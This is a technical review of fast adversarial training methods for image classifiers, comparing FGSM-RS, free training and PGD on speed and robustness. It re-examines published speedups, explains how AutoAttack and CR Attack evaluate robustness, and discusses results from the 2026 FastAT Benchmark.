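PGD-7 ended 4.6 points above FGSM-RS in robust accuracy and took 5.7 times as long. Doubling the FGSM-RS run from 15 epochs to 30 added about one point, while extending PGD-7 from 10 epochs to 40 added more than five. The 45% target is just below the best FGSM-RS result in the paper, and PGD-7 reaches it well before its accuracy stops rising, so comparing the times to 45% misses the later gap in accuracy. No FGSM-RS run got above 46.06%, so these runs can't give a speedup for any higher target.

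FGSM-RS does have an advantage at small compute budgets. In the 12 minutes FGSM-RS took to reach 46.06%, PGD-7 could complete about seven epochs. PGD-7 needed 10 epochs to reach 45%, so it would have finished below FGSM-RS. If FGSM-RS stays near 46% however long it trains, PGD-7 overtakes it somewhere between 17 and 69 minutes on this GPU.

A target for robust accuracy alone also leaves out clean accuracy, the accuracy on unmodified images. Free training matched FGSM-RS on robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 5.4 points lower, so under this recipe it produced a worse model and took longer to train.

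The claim that FGSM-RS is "as effective" as PGD training holds on CIFAR-10 against the original network's 45.80%, but not against the 50.69% that Wong and colleagues got from their own PGD-7 training. Their evidence on MNIST is stronger. They trained small networks with each method and computed the exact share of test images that no permitted perturbation could make the network misclassify. At a radius of 0.1 (with pixel values running from 0 to 1), the share was 96.7% for PGD training and 96.8% for FGSM-RS. Exact verification took too long at a radius of 0.3, but accuracy under a PGD attack at that radius was 89.90% for PGD training and 88.77% for FGSM-RS. However, MNIST is a much easier problem than CIFAR-10, and the networks had only two convolutional layers.

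### Free training's sevenfold speedup

The earlier speedup claim for free training rests on a similar comparison. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues reported that PGD-7 took 6.9 times as long as free training with m = 8. Wong and colleagues timed the two public codebases on one GPU and got a ratio of 7.4, so the measured speedup was about the same on other hardware.

Free training's robustness in that comparison was slightly better than PGD-7's.

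| Method | Dataset | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free training (m = 8) | CIFAR-10 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 46.19% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | CIFAR-10 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 45.29% | 5,418 |
| Free training (m = 8) | CIFAR-100 | 62.13% | 25.88% | 25.58% | 780 |
| PGD-7 | CIFAR-100 | 59.87% | 22.76% | 22.52% | 5,157 |

This comparison is better controlled than the 6-minute one. Both methods used a WideResNet-32-10, and for CIFAR-100 Shafahi and colleagues trained the PGD-7 model themselves with the code of Mądry and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, the baseline was a single PGD-7 model that Mądry and colleagues had released. Shafahi and colleagues repeated their own m = 8 run five times, though, and its robust accuracy under a 20-step attack with 20 restarts varied by only 0.19 points.

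The published speedup is in doubt because the PGD-7 baseline may have been weak. Under the newer recipe, PGD-7 reached 50.69% robust accuracy with a much smaller network, about five points above the WideResNet that free training had matched. Robust overfitting is a likely cause, since a 205-epoch run can easily continue past the peak in robust test accuracy, though neither paper tested this. Free training gained no robustness from the newer recipe (46.18%, against 46.33% in the original paper under a somewhat weaker attack). It therefore matched PGD-7 under the 2017 recipe but fell behind under the newer one.

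Small changes to the training recipe also affect free training's results. With m = 10, Shafahi and colleagues measured 46.31% accuracy under PGD-20. When they switched to a slightly deeper WideResNet and a batch size of 256, accuracy rose to 48.03%. This 1.7-point gain is larger than the difference between free training and PGD-7 on CIFAR-10 in the table.

In their abstract, Shafahi and colleagues report that free training is 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods. Only the lower figure comes from timed runs on the same dataset and network. The upper figure refers to an ImageNet model that Xie and colleagues trained against a 30-step attack on 128 GPUs, at about 31 times the compute of ordinary training. Their model was a ResNet-101 trained to resist targeted attacks, which try to force one particular wrong label, whereas free training on ImageNet used a ResNet-50 and untargeted attacks.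 The factor of 30 is therefore a ratio of step counts between two different projects.

A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of Shafahi and colleagues' paper questioned another part of the claim, that a larger m requires no extra compute. With the total number of passes fixed, a larger m means fewer sweeps through the data, and the reviewer doubted that training would converge in very few sweeps. Free training later needed 10 sweeps to reach 45%, which is consistent with the reviewer's doubt.

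### ImageNet: 52 hours against 12

On ImageNet, the published training times were 12 hours for FGSM-RS and about 50 for free training, both reaching 43% robust accuracy at a radius of 2/255. This comparison is cleaner than the one on CIFAR-10 because both methods trained a ResNet-50 on the same four-GPU machine. Most of the FGSM-RS code for ImageNet was also copied from the free-training code, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. But the 12.14 hours for FGSM-RS were measured in mixed precision, and the 52.20 hours for free training in single precision.

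| Method | Epochs | Passes per image | Hours, single precision | Hours, mixed precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free training (m = 4) | 92 | 92 | 52.20 | 38.76 |
| FGSM-RS | 15 | 30 | 14.59 | 12.14 |

The published speedup is 4.3x. It falls to 3.2x when both methods use mixed precision and to 3.6x when both use single precision. The ratio of passes is 3.1, which suggests that nearly all of the remaining speedup comes from the shorter run.

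The FGSM-RS run was shorter because of its recipe, which added two more DAWNBench techniques to the cyclic learning rate and mixed precision. It progressively resized the training images, and it stopped applying weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero at every update, to the layers that normalize the network's activations. Resizing seems to have saved little time per pass over the training set. Free training took 25.28 minutes per pass in mixed precision, so thirty passes would take 12.6 hours. The FGSM-RS run with resizing took almost as long, 12.14 hours, because its later phases used larger images, which are slower to train on. The benefit of resizing must therefore come mostly from reaching good accuracy in 15 epochs.

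Wong and colleagues also tested free training in a short run, using the FGSM-RS recipe with three replays per batch. With equal passes at a radius of 4/255, its accuracy was about three points below that of FGSM-RS. Raising free training's step from 4/255 to 5/255 narrowed the gap slightly, with free training at 27.81% and FGSM-RS at 30.18%. Free training's own 92-epoch recipe reached 31.08%. At equal compute, FGSM-RS itself was therefore worth between two and three points.

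"Fast is better than free" did not tune its ImageNet recipe for free training, because the dataset was too large for the kind of search it had run on CIFAR-10, and it cautioned that free training might recover its accuracy with more epochs. The CIFAR-10 results give some support to this caution. Free training's best maximum learning rate there was a fifth of that for FGSM-RS, so a schedule that suits FGSM-RS may well be too aggressive for free training on ImageNet too. The reported clean accuracies are also identical for the 15-epoch and 30-epoch runs (49.87% with the smaller step and 50.48% with the larger). One set is probably a copying error, so the clean accuracy of these runs is uncertain.

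The two published recipes matched in robust accuracy, but FGSM-RS had lower clean accuracy than free training. At 2/255, FGSM-RS had 60.90% and free training 64.37%. At 4/255, the figures were 55.45% and 60.42%.

Free training was a modest baseline on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues compared it with PGD-2 training at 4/255, using the same network and settings.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-50) | Minutes |
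|---|---|---|---|
| Free training (m = 4) | 60.21% | 31.88% | 3,016 |
| PGD-2 | 64.13% | 36.35% | 10,435 |

PGD-2 took 3.5 times as long, and its robust accuracy was 4.5 points higher and its clean accuracy almost 4 points higher. FGSM-RS scored 30.28% under a comparable attack, about six points below PGD-2. Neither paper includes a PGD-2 run with the fast recipe, so it isn't clear how much of the six-point gap comes from the single-step attack and how much from the shorter run.

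Shafahi and colleagues addressed the gap by using the saved time to train a larger network. Free training took about 2.4 times as long on a ResNet-152 as on a ResNet-50, which was still less time than PGD-2 took on the ResNet-50. The larger network's robust accuracy under PGD-50 was 36.04%, within half a point of PGD-2. This is an advantage for someone who can use a larger network, but it doesn't help someone who needs a ResNet-50, perhaps because the classifier has to run quickly after training.

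### Later reruns

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reran parts of these comparisons on CIFAR-10 with the network, cyclic schedule and 16-bit training of Wong and colleagues, using five random seeds. FGSM-RS scored 45.60% and PGD-10 scored 50.48%, a gap of 4.9 points, close to the 4.6 in the original paper. Their PGD-10 runs made almost as many passes as the 40-epoch PGD-7 run and scored within a quarter of a point of it.

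They also trained PGD-2 at 8/255 with the same recipe and got better robustness than had been reported for two specialized fast methods with the same number of attack steps. PGD-2 is a plain method, so the improvement came from the recipe, which suggests that the recipe also explains some of the differences between published fast methods. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, free training again needed more epochs than the other methods, 45 compared with 15.

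On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reran the short schedule at 2/255 and 4/255 and saw no catastrophic overfitting, even in FGSM training without a random start. This supports the 12-hour recipe at those radii, but they warned that ImageNet training takes too much compute to repeat over many seeds. At 6/255, the robust accuracy of FGSM-RS collapsed after three epochs.

Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark is the most direct check on speed alone, because it trains every method in the same codebase, on the same network, for 100 epochs. On CIFAR-10, PGD training took 6,954 seconds and FGSM-RS took 1,902, a ratio of 3.7, which is close to the 4.1 that Wong and colleagues measured for one epoch. Free training's speedup over PGD was 3.5, about half the sevenfold figure in the original paper, though the 3.5 depends on an uncertain epoch count.

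On small datasets, choosing a faster method now saves much less time than it once did. In these runs, 100 epochs of PGD training take just under two hours, compared with 83 hours for the original recipe. Using FGSM-RS instead of PGD saves about 84 minutes.

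## Why do weak attacks make cheap methods look better than they are?

Nearly every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet robust accuracy quoted so far comes from a PGD attack. Such a figure counts the images on which PGD failed, which can include images that a stronger attack would make the model misclassify. PGD overestimates robust accuracy more for some models than for others, so the comparisons between multi-step, free and fast training may not hold. Two single-step methods lose more than 13 points on CIFAR-10 when a stronger test replaces PGD.

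### Four ways PGD can fail

PGD moves by a fixed step, and the best step size differs from model to model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked dozens of published models with six versions of PGD, each with 100 steps and five restarts. The versions used three step sizes (a tenth of the radius, a quarter of it and twice the radius), each with and without momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next one. Across the six versions, robust accuracy ranged from 44.81% to 46.46% on the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, from 45.90% to 47.45% on the FGSM-RS network of Wong and colleagues, and from 43.63% to 48.83% on the free-trained network of Shafahi and colleagues. A poor choice of step size could therefore overstate the robustness of free training by about five points,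 and that of the other two methods by less than two.

Adding steps often doesn't make an attack stronger. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few steps unless the step size is extremely small, but that very small step sizes do not reach better results. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength, and a PGD-100 result may be hardly more reliable than a PGD-20 result.

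The loss function can also leave the attack without a direction. PGD usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss. If z_i is the network's raw score (logit) for class i, and p_i the probability it assigns to that class, the gradient of this loss for an image of class y is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and every term is nearly zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would still work, but computers round very small numbers to zero. Suppose the correct class has a raw score 2 higher than the second-highest class. The second class's probability is then e⁻², or about 0.14, times that of the correct class. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every classification unchanged but shrinks this factor to e⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic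 rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD stays where it started. In 16-bit arithmetic, which fast training recipes use to save time, multiplying by 10 is enough.

Croce and Hein used a published CIFAR-10 model to show how a weak attack can overstate robustness. Almost every entry of the model's gradient was zero, and PGD barely worked. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which changes no classification, made the same attack far more effective.

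The fourth failure comes from single-step training itself. The training loss falls whenever the network makes one gradient step harmless, which it can do by bending the loss surface so that the gradient at the starting point no longer points toward a strong attack. Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, sorted training images by whether the network classified them correctly before and after the FGSM attack. After catastrophic overfitting set in, the attack helped the network by pushing most of the images it had misclassified into their correct class.

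Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, describes how the distortion reinforces itself. Some single-step perturbations fail to mislead the classifier, and training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more such perturbations. Lin attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let the network defeat the training attack without becoming robust. Multi-step PGD exposes a full collapse, but a partial distortion is harder to detect because PGD also relies on local gradients.

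### What each part of AutoAttack does

AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings on every model, so the tester has nothing to tune. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences. Two of its parts use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size:

1. Start with a step of 2ε, twice the radius.
2. Take an ordinary PGD step, then blend it with the previous movement, weighting the new step 0.75 and the old one 0.25.
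3. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there.
4. After halving, go back to the best point found so far.

With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The first interval is long so that the attack can explore the permitted region with large steps, and later ones are short so that it can refine its best point. At a radius of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255, and five halvings reduce it to 0.5/255. The intervals scale with the total number of steps, so a longer attack explores for longer.

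APGD sets its step size automatically. With the cross-entropy loss, it beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 of 43 models. But it lowered mean robust accuracy only slightly, to 54.00% from 54.84% under PGD with the step size that most often worked best. Replacing the loss function lowered the mean under APGD much further, to 48.53%.

The replacement is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

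$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{s_1-s_3}$$

Here s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest raw scores. The numerator is the best rival's score minus the correct class's, so the loss is positive exactly when the classification is wrong. The denominator removes the effect of scale. If the correct class scores 6 and the next two score 4 and 1, the loss is (4 − 6)/(6 − 1) = −0.4, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. Over-confidence in the network therefore can't make this attack's gradients vanish, as it can with cross-entropy.

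AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which aims at one chosen wrong class t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=\frac{z_t-z_y}{s_1-\tfrac12\,(s_3+s_4)}$$

The denominator now uses the average of the third and fourth highest scores. With the old denominator, the loss would equal −1 whenever the target was the third-ranked class, and the attack would have no gradient to follow. APGD runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10. This catches images that an untargeted attack misses because it keeps moving toward the highest-scoring wrong class when another class is easier to reach. For the FGSM-RS network, accuracy was 46.64% under untargeted APGD with the DLR loss and 43.22% under the targeted version.

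The third part is the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB). PGD maximizes a loss within a fixed radius, while FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. An image counts as broken if that perturbation fits within the radius. FAB uses gradients of the raw scores, which makes it less vulnerable to vanishing cross-entropy gradients. AutoAttack uses the targeted version with nine target classes because the untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at each step, which takes too much compute on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

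Square Attack, the fourth part, makes random changes to square patches of the image and uses the network's output scores to keep the changes that bring it closer to a mistake, for up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so a bent or discontinuous loss surface can't disrupt its search the way it disrupts gradient-based attacks. It is usually the weakest of the four on ordinary models, but it exposes defences whose apparent strength comes from useless gradients.

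AutoAttack then counts an image as robust only if the network classifies the original correctly and all four attacks fail. Robust accuracy under the combined attacks can be lower than under any single one, because different attacks break different images.

### What AutoAttack did to the early claims

The table gives Croce and Hein's results for six networks, four on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 and two on MNIST at 0.3. The last column shows the published robust accuracy as they list it.

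| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| FGSM-RS, CIFAR-10 | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% | 46.06% |
| Free training, CIFAR-10 | 43.66% | 41.64% | 43.44% | 51.95% | 41.47% | 46.19% |
| Bilateral training, CIFAR-10 | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
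| PGD training, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| FGSM-RS, MNIST | 86.68% | 86.34% | 88.28% | 83.07% | 82.93% | 88.77% |

Free training was about a point ahead of PGD training under PGD-100 but is 2.6 points behind under AutoAttack. FGSM-RS is less than a point behind PGD training under AutoAttack, even though it uses a much smaller network. However, the PGD baseline uses the original recipe, not the stronger one of Wong and colleagues.

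Bilateral adversarial training, which Wang and Zhang presented in 2019 as a fast way to train more robust models, is the extreme case, losing 40 points of robust accuracy under stronger attacks. Its accuracy was still 69.62% under cross-entropy APGD, so adjusting the step size did not reveal the weakness. The targeted DLR loss and FAB did, and counting only the images that survived every attack lowered the accuracy by another two points.

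On MNIST, Square Attack found weaknesses that the gradient attacks missed. The gap between PGD training and FGSM-RS grew from about one point in the published results to 5.6 points under AutoAttack, although the two networks have different designs.

These early results do not show that published figures overstated the robustness of cheap methods more than that of others. AutoAttack lowered the published figure by 2.85 points for FGSM-RS, 4.72 for free training, 3.00 for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and 4.58 for that of Rice and colleagues. The papers also used PGD attacks of different strengths. Across 49 models of all kinds, AutoAttack lowered the published figure for 48, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them.

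### Is the gap wider for single-step methods?

A fair comparison needs one PGD attack and one AutoAttack run on models trained in the same way. Pan and Yao report both in their 2026 benchmark, averaged over three random seeds. The table lists every method they tested on CIFAR-10, sorted by the gap between PGD-50 and AutoAttack accuracy. The last two columns give the same gap, in percentage points, on the other two datasets.

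| Method | PGD-50, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | Gap, CIFAR-10 | Gap, CIFAR-100 | Gap, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLE | 47.19% | 32.46% | 14.73 | 5.13 | 6.10 |
| SSAT | 51.46% | 38.33% | 13.13 | 4.27 | 5.61 |
| FGSM-UAP | 55.77% | 49.44% | 6.33 | 5.23 | 7.47 |
| FGSM-CUAP | 55.58% | 49.55% | 6.03 | 5.55 | 6.94 |
| FGSM-FUAP | 55.75% | 49.73% | 6.02 | 5.41 | 6.99 |
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99% | 5.98 | 5.80 | 6.64 |
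| FGSM-PGI | 55.82% | 49.89% | 5.93 | 5.56 | 6.74 |
| FGSM-PCO | 54.18% | 48.52% | 5.66 | 5.72 | 7.48 |
| N-FGSM | 53.07% | 47.77% | 5.30 | 5.49 | 6.43 |
| Plain FGSM | 42.49% | 37.28% | 5.21 | 4.56 | 6.05 |
| FGSM-RS | 48.27% | 43.09% | 5.18 | 5.90 | 6.52 |
| ZeroGrad | 51.06% | 45.94% | 5.12 | 5.15 | 6.58 |
| N-AAER | 52.37% | 47.38% | 4.99 | 4.21 | not listed |
| GradAlign | 52.87% | 47.99% | 4.88 | 5.55 | 6.45 |
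| GAT | 53.81% | 49.15% | 4.66 | 4.61 | 5.61 |
| NuAT | 54.63% | 50.10% | 4.53 | 7.22 | 4.88 |
| Free training | 48.83% | 44.34% | 4.49 | 5.43 | 6.30 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 53.12% | 48.64% | 4.48 | 5.88 | 6.97 |
| FGSM-MEP-CS | 49.80% | 45.35% | 4.45 | 6.00 | 7.94 |
| PGD training, weight averaging | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.68 | 5.00 | 6.38 |
| PGD training | 46.31% | 44.33% | 1.98 | 4.38 | 5.74 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between accuracy under PGD-50 and under AutoAttack is wider for all 18 single-step methods and for free training than for either version of multi-step training. The difference is large enough to change which method ranks higher. LIET, a 2025 single-step method that withholds label information during training, beats PGD training with weight averaging by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but trails it by 0.5 points under AutoAttack. Seven single-step methods beat that multi-step baseline under PGD-50,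 and none does under AutoAttack.

The pattern is much weaker on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, 14 of the 18 single-step methods have a wider gap than PGD training with weight averaging, and on Tiny-ImageNet 12 of 17 do. The median single-step gap is wider than that baseline's by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on Tiny-ImageNet.

Single-step training may not be the cause of the 1.6 points. The two multi-step rows use the same kind of training attack, but the gap is 1.7 points wider for the one with weight averaging. The rest of the training recipe can therefore change the gap about as much as the choice between one step and several. Pan and Yao conclude that PGD alone may overestimate robustness, but they do not test why the overestimate varies.

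The two largest gaps have different explanations. ELLE, which penalizes curvature in the loss, has a standard deviation of 25.27 points under AutoAttack over its three seeds. A spread that large suggests that one run collapsed. If the other two runs scored alike, the reported means and standard deviations are enough to work out approximate scores for both kinds of run:

| Test | Two ordinary runs | Third run |
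|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 52.7% | 46.7% |
| PGD-20 | 52.3% | 42.0% |
| PGD-50 | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| AutoAttack | 47.1% | 3.3% |

In this reconstruction, the ordinary runs have a gap of about five points, in line with the other methods. The third run has almost no robustness, although its accuracy under PGD-50 is still 37%. Its accuracy keeps falling as PGD takes more steps, which is a sign that the attack has not converged. But a tester who ran only PGD-10 would have seen a model six points worse than the others and would have had little reason for alarm. Pan and Yao's checkpoint selection relies on PGD-10, so it would not reliably screen out such a model.

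SSAT shows no such warning sign. Its accuracy is 52.40% under PGD-10, 51.70% under PGD-20 and 51.46% under PGD-50, so the attack looks as though it has converged. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy is 38.33%, with a standard deviation of only 1.55 points, so one bad seed does not explain the gap. The large gap is specific to CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 SSAT's gap is one of the smallest in the table.

### Where AutoAttack falls short

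AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For one defence with a discontinuous classifier, robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and 20.44% under Square Attack alone. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts, accuracy on a sample of 500 images fell to 8.0%. Defences that add randomness need a different procedure, because the same image can get a different label each time. For these, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and left FAB out.

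For this reason, careful testers also use adaptive attacks, which are designed around the particular defence. The evaluation checklist that Carlini and colleagues drew up in 2019 includes them, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* still follows that checklist in 2026. Free and fast training change how a network learns its weights and usually produce an ordinary classifier with no random parts, so AutoAttack suits them better than it suits more exotic defences.

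A good gradient attack seems to miss much less on strong models trained with several steps. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared AutoAttack with GAMA, a single gradient attack with a better-designed loss, on eight models at 8/255. The two differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points. For such models, most of PGD's error seems to come from its loss function.

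AutoAttack's running time is a problem for research on fast training. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that testing the top two CIFAR-10 models on the public leaderboard RobustBench took 114.6 and 177.0 hours on one V100 GPU. Those networks are far larger than a ResNet-18, but the test is slow for small networks too. On the CIFAR models in the paper's comparison, AutoAttack used roughly 78 forward and 20 backward passes per image for each percentage point of robust accuracy, because images that resist the attack take the longest to test.

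By that rule, testing a model with 50% robust accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 39 million forward and 10 million backward computations. Training with N-FGSM for 100 epochs takes about 10 million of each. If a backward computation takes twice as long as a forward one, the test needs about twice as much compute as the training, so a model trained in half an hour would take roughly an hour to test. For the 15-epoch recipe of Wong and colleagues, the test needs about 13 times as much compute as the training.

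Testing fewer images saves time. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images. At 50% robust accuracy, the margin of error is then about three percentage points either way, which is larger than the differences between most of the fast methods in the table above.

### Cheaper tests

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation the attack needs. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) progressively drops the images that are hardest to break, uses its steps on the rest, and adapts its starting points to each model. The most developed recent option is Pan and colleagues' CR Attack, which temporarily lets perturbations exceed the permitted radius.

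CR Attack runs in blocks of 30 steps. It targets a few likely wrong classes in turn and maximizes the difference between the loss for the correct class and the loss for the target. The step size starts at half the radius and halves with each new block. During the first ten steps of each block, the perturbation may exceed the radius by one step size, so at a radius of 8/255 it can reach 12/255 in the first block. Later in the block, the attack briefly shrinks the limit below the radius, which partly restarts the search. After every step, it clips a copy of the image to the true radius and tests whether that copy fools the network, so every success it reports is valid.

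CR Attack found a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench models, with 38 times fewer forward and 16 times fewer backward computations on average. The improvement is usually small. On one WideResNet, robust accuracy was 67.55% under CR Attack and 67.73% under AutoAttack, a difference of 18 images out of 10,000. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 random seeds, and it failed every time on ten of them. Testing with CR Attack would add about three minutes to the half-hour N-FGSM run.

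These 105 models are the strongest available, and few of them used single-step training. The FastAT Benchmark tests CR Attack on the models where PGD is least reliable. CR Attack and AutoAttack agree within 0.2 points in 59 of its 62 combinations of method and dataset. On SSAT they give 38.32% and 38.33%, so a well-designed gradient attack can find the 13 points that PGD misses there.

The two cases where CR Attack misses more are both unstable single-step runs. It gives ELLE 39.77% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against AutoAttack's 32.46%, and NuAT 17.66% on CIFAR-100, against 14.41%. If the reconstruction above is right, CR Attack left ELLE's third run with about 25% robust accuracy when the true figure was at most 3%. CR Attack relies entirely on gradients, so it has no counterpart to Square Attack when gradients are misleading. It works well for quickly comparing many stable models, but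 a single-step model still needs the full AutoAttack for a reliable score.

Chao Pan is the first author of CR Attack, LIET and the FastAT Benchmark, so an independent rerun would be useful. However, the benchmark's AutoAttack results do not favour LIET, which scores below the multi-step baseline on both CIFAR datasets.

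## What happens when all methods are trained under one recipe?

Most of the speedup in the early papers came from smaller networks, shorter schedules and newer code, so a comparison of the methods themselves has to keep these the same. Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark for this purpose and released it in April 2026. Its 21 entries are 18 single-step methods, free training, and PGD training with and without weight averaging. Pan and Yao complain that the top entries on public leaderboards differ in network, training length and data, with some using hundreds of millions of synthetic images, so it is impossible to tell how much of a score comes from the training method.

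### The common recipe

Every method gets the same settings, apart from the few that belong to the method itself.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet |
| Radius | 8/255 on all three datasets |
| Length | 100 epochs, 128 images per batch |
| Optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 0.1, momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0005 |
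| Schedule | One-cycle (the learning rate rises, then falls) |
| Label smoothing | 0.4 |
| Weight averaging | Decay 0.9995 |
| Data | Original training images only |
| Repeats | Three random seeds |
| Final model | The checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images (2,000 on Tiny-ImageNet) |

The usual training target puts all the probability on the correct class. Label smoothing moves some of it to the other classes, which discourages the network from becoming over-confident. In its usual form, a factor of 0.4 with ten classes sets the target at 0.64 for the correct class and 0.04 for each of the others.

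After every batch, weight averaging updates its copy of the weights:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar\theta + 0.0005\,\theta$$

The copy is mostly an average over the last 2,000 or so updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10. The results for PGD training cast doubt on Pan and Yao's argument that smoothing and averaging give no method an advantage because every method gets both.

### Results on CIFAR-10

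The table shows eight of the 21 methods, ranked by accuracy under AutoAttack because PGD overstates the robustness of many of the single-step methods. The ± figure is the standard deviation over the three seeds, and the last column is the time of averaged PGD training divided by the time of each method.

| Method | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 1.0 |
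| NuAT | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 | 2.4 |
| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 2.7 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% ± 0.38 | 1,824 | 3.9 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 3.6 |
| Free training | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 1,979 | 3.6 |
| PGD training, no averaging | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 | 1.0 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 | 3.7 |

The best single-step methods come within half a point of averaged PGD training in less than half the time. FGSM-RS, the method behind the original claim of equal robustness, trails by more than seven points, and its results vary more across seeds than most methods differ from each other. Most of the progress since 2020 has therefore come from newer single-step methods.

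The 21 methods fall into groups by training time. Nine, including free training, took 1,824 to 2,142 seconds. Another nine took 2,552 to 2,997 seconds, GradAlign took nearly twice as long as those, and the two versions of PGD training took about 7,000 seconds. Methods within a group used nearly equal compute, so their scores can be compared directly. In the fastest group, accuracy ranges from 37.28% for plain FGSM to 48.64% for FGSM-RS-CS. In the next group, every method except the unstable ELLE scores between 48.52% and 50.10%.

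Free training was less robust than N-FGSM by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10, 3.1 on CIFAR-100 and 5.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. It took 2% longer to train on CIFAR-10, and training times were similar on the other two datasets. The number of replays is unknown, so a better setting might narrow these gaps.

### How the three leading fast methods work

NuAT (2021) adds a penalty on how much the attack changes the network's outputs. For a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, the raw scores form a table of 128 rows and 10 columns. NuAT computes this table for the clean images (Z_c) and for the attacked images (Z_a), and adds the nuclear norm of the difference to the loss:

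$$\lambda\,\lVert Z_c - Z_a\rVert_*$$

The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is zero only when the attack changes none of the scores. NuAT needs a third forward pass for the clean images, which is consistent with it taking 1.5 times as long to train as N-FGSM.

LIET (2025) is based on a different explanation of catastrophic overfitting. A single-step perturbation depends on the image's correct label, so it can contain a pattern that reveals the label, and the network can learn to classify by that pattern instead of the image. According to *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, which introduced the method, some of these patterns transfer from one image to another after a collapse. LIET estimates a typical pattern for each class and randomly adds it to or subtracts it from each image before computing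 the attack, so the pattern no longer reliably reveals the label. It also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

FGSM-RS-CS (2023) keeps the FGSM-RS attack but adds a term to the loss that limits how much it can change from one epoch to the next. The term is there because sudden jumps in the training loss accompany catastrophic overfitting.

### Harder datasets and the spread over seeds

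On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, LIET is the strongest single-step method, and on Tiny-ImageNet its mean score is higher than that of averaged PGD training. With only three runs per method, the differences need checking against the variation between runs. If two methods have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over three runs each, the standard error of the difference between their means is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{3}}$$

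| Dataset | Best single-step method | PGD training, weight averaging | Difference (points) | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.10% (NuAT) | 50.49% | −0.39 | 0.14 | −2.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.64% (LIET) | 26.90% | −0.26 | 0.12 | −2.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 19.88% (LIET) | 19.77% | +0.11 | 0.11 | +1.0 |

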